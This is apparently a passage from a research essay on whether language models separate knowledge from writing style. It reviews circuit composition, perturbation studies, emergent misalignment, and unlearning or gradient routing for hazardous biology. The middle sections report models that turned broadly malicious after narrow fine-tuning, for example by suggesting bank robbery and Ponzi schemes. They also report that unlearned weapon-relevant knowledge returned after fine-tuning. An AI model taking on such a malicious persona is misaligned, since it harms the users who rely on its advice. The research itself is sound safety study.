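None of these fine-tuning results shows how a model is organised internally. Suppose one model stores the link between lisinopril and coughing once and uses a separate direction to control the phrasing, while another stores the link twice, once in the language of hospital letters and once in that of forums. Fine-tuning on 1,000 friendly replies could make both models chatty without either losing any medical facts. Their outputs would look the same, even though only the first model stores knowledge separately from register.

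A behavioural test of separability is more informative when the model fails it. If making a model chattier reliably made its medical answers worse, that would count against separability, at least for that method of changing the style. If the answers stay as good, then style and medical knowledge can vary independently in the output, which separability requires but which could also happen without it.

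Le and Li's experiment comes closer to testing how tuning affects a model's internals. They took the neurons they had found in the pretrained LLaMA2-7B and switched them off in the chat version. Switching off the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy in Vietnamese from 40.7% to 28.7%, but in English only from 47.2% to 44.3%. Some neurons evidently keep their role through tuning, but this result is about a language rather than a writing style, and switching off the English set again harmed Vietnamese more than English.

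The same design would work for register. Researchers could find the parts that a pretrained model uses to name lisinopril in a hospital letter, switch them off in the tuned version, and ask about the cough in the style of a forum post. If the tuned model could no longer name the drug, that would show that it relies on the same medical knowledge as the pretrained model, even in a different register.

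## What separate sub-skills would mean for generalisation

If subject knowledge, patient modelling and writing style are separate sub-skills, a model should be able to use the same knowledge of lisinopril in a hospital letter and a forum post. It should also be able to recombine familiar sub-skills in new ways, for example by explaining a rare skin disease to a frightened pharmacist in forum style, even if no training text did all three. The sub-skills should also be isolated, so that a developer can change one without affecting the others. Recombination and isolation depend on different features of the network, and a model can have either without the other.

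### Recombination needs a common format

Suppose the training text covers three subjects in three registers, but includes only six of the nine pairings. A model might learn a separate unit for each of these six, such as cardiology in letters or cardiology in forum posts. The units share no parts, so deleting one leaves the other five intact. But the model has no unit for the three missing pairings, and correcting a fact about a heart drug in the letter unit doesn't correct it in the forum unit.

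A model might learn one part for each of three subjects and one for each of three registers. These six parts can cover all nine pairings, but only if they share an interface, a common format for writing and reading results. A subject part might write the right drug along a fixed direction in the residual stream, and a register part might read that direction and choose between "lisinopril" and "your blood pressure tablet". If later training changed the directions for drugs, every register part would misread them.

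Sub-skills need a shared interface to recombine, but must share few parts to be isolated. A model that does everything with the same neurons might recombine its sub-skills well but isolate none of them. Li and Subramani similarly suggest that reused components help a model generalise. To have both benefits, a model needs separate parts and an interface that stays stable while those parts change.

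### Joining two circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested whether circuits for simple tasks combine into circuits for other tasks. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Given A B C, for example, "repeat" produces A B C A B C, "reverse" produces C B A, and "echo" produces A B C C. For each operation, they searched for a small set of activations that could do the task while every other activation stayed at its average value. They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation in either circuit.

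| Circuit left working | Accuracy on echo | Accuracy on repeat | Accuracy on reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The joint circuit can echo, which neither circuit could do alone, but it almost loses the ability to reverse. Joining the circuits for reversing and for swapping the first and last symbols had a similar but weaker effect. Accuracy on moving the first symbol to the end rose to 33%, compared with 0% and 7% for the separate circuits, while accuracy on reversing fell to 45%.

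The activations outside the joint circuit may cause the loss of reversing. Mondorf and colleagues fixed these at their average values from the repeat task, which could push the network towards repeating even when all the parts for reversing work. A sub-skill may therefore fail even when its parts are intact, because the rest of the network is in the wrong state.

The success with echo is weaker evidence of recombination than it looks. The full model had trained on echo and did it almost perfectly, so the joint circuit may have recovered an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The joint circuit was also large, keeping nearly 30% of the activations, compared with 15% for echo's own circuit.

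The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether one could do the other's task. The circuits for reversing and swapping had one of the highest overlaps (a Jaccard index of 0.42), yet the reversing circuit got only 1% of swaps right. The repeat circuit shared less with the copying circuit (0.27) but copied with 90% accuracy. The copying circuit could not repeat at all, although repeating is copying twice. It may lack whatever makes the network start again, and combining skills in new ways requires that kind of connection.

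A test closer to the doctor's reply would leave some pairings of subject and writing style out of the training text. A researcher could train a model on cardiology in both letters and forum posts but on dermatology only in letters, then measure how well it predicts forum posts about skin disease. Comparing it with a second model that was also trained on dermatology forum posts would show how much the missing pairing reduces accuracy.

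### The same illness in different words

Researchers can also test isolation in a model's behaviour, by changing the patient or the style and checking whether the medical decision stays the same. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this with 800 clinical texts in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They took 100 questions from cancer patients and Reddit users and had a language model write four new versions of each. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added hedges such as "maybe", and one added colourful language such as "wow" and "really". The researchers turned another 100 cases into conversations and summaries.

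Four models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, whether she should see a clinician, and whether she needed a test, referral or other resource. No student saw two versions of the same case. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all now several generations old.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured this with mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original text helps to predict the answer to the altered one. But mutual information is also low when nearly all the answers are the same. If a student says "yes" to half of 100 cases and then changes 10 answers on the altered text, five in each direction, the mutual information is 0.37. If a model says "yes" to 99 of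 the cases both times, but to a different 99, it changes only two answers, yet its mutual information is almost zero.

The models recommended home management for almost nobody and extra resources for almost everybody, so their low scores could reflect constant answers instead of unstable ones. The students' answers seem to have changed a good deal. On the cancer questions, the students' majority answer about home management matched the models' in 38% of the original cases and 94% of the colourful ones. Three of the four models almost never recommended home management for these patients, so the rise must come mostly from students who stopped recommending it. Words such as "really" and "very" may have made the symptoms sound worse, in which case the clinical content changed too.

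The study therefore gives no reliable figure for how much more the models changed than the students. But even by the researchers' own account, the students' decisions changed about 20% more than the models' when a conversation or summary replaced the original case. Summaries led them to recommend home management more often and resources less often.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about where a model stores its sub-skills, because a model could store information about gender and medicine in entirely separate parts and still use both when choosing a treatment.

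### Bad advice that spreads

Fine-tuning is a sharper test of whether sub-skills are isolated, because researchers know which subject they changed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions from one field, with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 other questions and counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

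Training the model on wrong advice in each field made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Ten of the 44 questions were about health, so they were closer to the training data for the copy trained on health advice, but the car example has no such overlap.

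The researchers also mixed wrong answers with correct ones. Subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had to make up 75% to cause even a mild effect. The effects of rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning spread in the same way, although a reward gives the model much less information than a written answer does.

### A model of the speaker

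To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment.

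Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model about many kinds of speaker, because knowing who is speaking helps to predict what comes next. Bad medical advice is more likely to come from a malicious speaker than from a careful one. Fine-tuning on such advice can therefore lower the loss by making the model write like a malicious speaker, who would also give bad advice about money.

An invented example shows how quickly training on harmful medical advice could affect financial advice. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the speaker is malicious. A malicious speaker gives harmful medical advice 80% of the time, and a careful speaker does so 1% of the time. One harmful answer raises the probability of a malicious speaker to 45%, and a second raises it to 98%. If both kinds of speaker give harmful financial advice at the same rates, the predicted chance of harmful financial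 advice rises from about 2% to 79%, even though every example was medical. Fine-tuning doesn't literally update probabilities this way, but it also favours changing the speaker, because that one change explains thousands of bad answers.

If medical skill sat in a sealed module and fine-tuning changed only that module, the model might tell patients to double their dose, but it wouldn't start recommending bank robbery. Emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour does spread to other subjects, is therefore evidence that subjects share a representation of the speaker, much as the gender activation taken from "prostate" also worked on nurses and teachers. This doesn't imply that subjects also share factual knowledge. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, so the model's knowledge of lisinopril could remain intact.

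Results from repairing the model support this account. Wang and colleagues took the copy that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice. Afterwards, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% after the same number of steps on secure code. But the copy trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on a different subject had reversed the shared change but left some of the coding habit.

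### Where the damage stays narrow

The effect is less universal than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two runs of each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs, while three other models were in just one. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67). They also point out that Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour. The figure was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

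Insecure code is a weak trigger, though. Other studies find the effect in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters when the trigger is bad advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on medical data, the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

They also found that models learned the narrow task before the broad change appeared. On average, the last saved version with no significant misalignment had already learned 93% of the coding task. Stopping training there would keep the damage narrow, at least on their tests. With medical training, early stopping avoided a general rise in untruthful answers in 67% of cases. However, the change may have started to spread even when tests find no significant misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while misaligned answers were still at 0%.

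Mixing in ordinary data can also limit the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each fine-tuning set was general chat, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, at 18%. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on diluted data, or given harmless training afterwards, showed no misalignment on general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training. So a model repaired on one set of questions could still misbehave on another.

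### One persona or many habits?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that how far misalignment spreads to a new prompt depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training data. They measured this resemblance before fine-tuning, by comparing each prompt's activations with the average for the training prompts. Closer prompts led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, and both choices tend to make a correlation look stronger. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations before fine-tuning predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

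Format affects how misalignment generalises, as does subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format in either direction cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated the subject of a prompt from its task and found that misalignment carried over well to new subjects when the task, such as giving advice, stayed the same, but dropped sharply when the task changed. This is a problem for any account in which the model simply becomes a bad character in every context.

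The internal direction for misalignment also varied with the training data. In one Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

These results rule out a single direction that works for every dataset, but a shared model of the speaker could still exist. Wang and colleagues found ten features that insecure code and bad advice activated in different patterns. A model could also represent a speaker who behaves differently in different situations, as people do. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that some misaligned models describe themselves as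 misaligned, while others give harmful answers but identify as aligned, so the change in the second group does not amount to a complete and consistent character.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest test of whether narrow behaviour and broad misalignment depend on a shared part of the model. Nadaf found a subspace related to personas in a 14-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, then removed it from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment evidently depended on the same subspace in this model.

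It remains unclear which pretraining text these representations come from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced persona features in four open models to web stories about villains and domination. Steering with such features caused misalignment in up to 62% of answers. Fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. This may be because villainous answers teach a model to speak as a villain, while the stories only teach it what villains do.

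### Forgetting a subject

A developer might also want to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, such as the biology that could help someone make a weapon. Unlearning methods try to do this to a trained model. RMU, one of the best known, changes the weights so that activations on hazardous text move towards a random direction, while activations on general text stay close to their original values.

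*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on the general knowledge exam MMLU stayed at 82.4%. On these scores, the biology looks cleanly separable from everything else.

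The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material. Its hazardous biology score rose back to 78.3%. The model could hardly have relearned all that biology from text about other subjects, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. RMU had blocked access to it, and general training restored that access.

Their own method, REX, tries to move the knowledge before deleting it:

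1. Add eight new experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text uses much more than general text does.
2. Train on hazardous text, changing only the new experts and the router, and on general text with the new experts switched off.
3. Delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

| Model | Original | After RMU | RMU, then fine-tuning | After REX | REX, with fine-tuning |
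|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

The figures are percentage accuracy on hazardous biology. REX holds up much better, though Intern-S2 still regained almost half of the accuracy it had lost. The test conditions also favoured REX. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning so that they could absorb any relevant learning, then deleted them again. Someone who downloaded the public model would not have those experts, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly that person could recover the knowledge.

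In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step produced the rest of the drop. Deleting the same number of random experts left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts did hold relevant knowledge, but much of it remained elsewhere in the model.

Accuracy fell most in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in its score. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell by 5.2 points, so its accuracy on those ten subjects fell by roughly 20 to 26 points. A developer who removed hazardous biology knowledge this way would also remove much ordinary medical knowledge.

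### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

Gradient routing controls where a model stores knowledge during pretraining, so researchers don't have to search for scattered knowledge later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of it to train a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero.

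To test the removal, they retrained the routed model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a normally trained model. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with RMU needed only 50. Routing therefore removed biology about as thoroughly as leaving those articles out of training. The routed model was also slightly worse at predicting general text, performing about as well as a normal model trained with 5% less computing power.

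The method also works when some labels are missing. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of Spanish were left unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only about as much Spanish from them as a normal model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved parts had begun to specialise, unlabelled Spanish also changed mainly those parts. Evidently, a small intervention early in training can produce a separation that sustains itself.

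When removing one subject damages related ones, the subjects do not necessarily share parts of the network. Shilov and colleagues also trained a model on everything except the biology articles, and it was worse at predicting medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It had never learned the biology that helps to predict medical text, so its medical loss did not come from an edit damaging its medical parts. Unlearning experiments need a model like this for comparison, because some of the medical loss after removing biology would occur even in a perfectly modular network.

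Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each feed-forward block, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of a block is

output = core(input) + the sum of module(input) over the modules that are switched on

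The core is always on. When the model trains on virology, every batch updates the virology module, but only some update the core. When it trains on general text, a random module is sometimes on, so the core learns to work with or without it.

Roland and colleagues trained models on children's stories, removed modules for particular themes, and compared the results with models that had never seen those themes. They scored each model by the share of normal training needed to reach the same loss. The model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters with that theme's module on, and 0.61 on stories about deadlines with that theme's module off, close to the 0.65 of a model trained without deadline stories. The gap between retained and removed abilities grew as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

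GRAM is also relevant to recombination. No more than one module was on at a time during training, but switching on several together did not make the model worse. All the modules read the same input and add to the same output, so they have the common format that recombination needs. But the scores measure each subject's text separately, so we can't tell from them whether the Lisp and nuclear physics modules could together write a reactor simulation that neither could write alone.

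Gradient routing, GRAM and the document pools in EMO show that a transformer can learn separate parts for separate subjects. They don't show that ordinary pretraining produces such parts, and the need for special training rules suggests that it often doesn't.

### A frightened user with a rash

Different kinds of organisation lead to different predictions about how a model will handle an unfamiliar case. Suppose a model has read about skin disease only in hospital letters, and about blood pressure in both letters and forum posts, and a frightened forum user asks it about a rash that appeared after she started a new drug. The table shows what to expect from three simplified models.

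| Test | Separate parts with a common format | A closed unit for each pairing | Mostly shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the user | Correct facts in forum style | Correct facts in letter style, or forum style with poor facts | Better the more the question resembles familiar text |
| Train on wrong facts about rashes, in letters only | Wrong facts about rashes in every register | Wrong facts in letters only | Errors may spread to other subjects and registers |
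| Delete the parts for skin disease | Facts about skin lost everywhere, response to fear intact | Letters about skin lost, everything else intact | Other abilities suffer too |

To put numbers on the first prediction, suppose the model gets the facts about rashes right in 90% of letters and recognises fear in 80% of forum posts. If the sub-skills are separate, share a format and fail independently, it should get both right for about 72% of frightened forum users with a rash. A much lower score would suggest that the sub-skills work individually but don't combine. In a model with mostly shared parts, the score should depend more on how close the question is to the training text, as Li and colleagues found for harmful answers.

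The second test should include questions that the doctor's reply never raises. If training a model on bad advice about rashes also makes it give bad advice about money, the two kinds of advice depend on something in common. To find out what, a researcher could ask the same model a factual question about which drugs cause rashes. If it answers correctly but still gives harmful advice, that would suggest the training changed its representation of the speaker and left its medical knowledge intact. Wrong answers as well as harmful advice would suggest the training also affected that knowledge.
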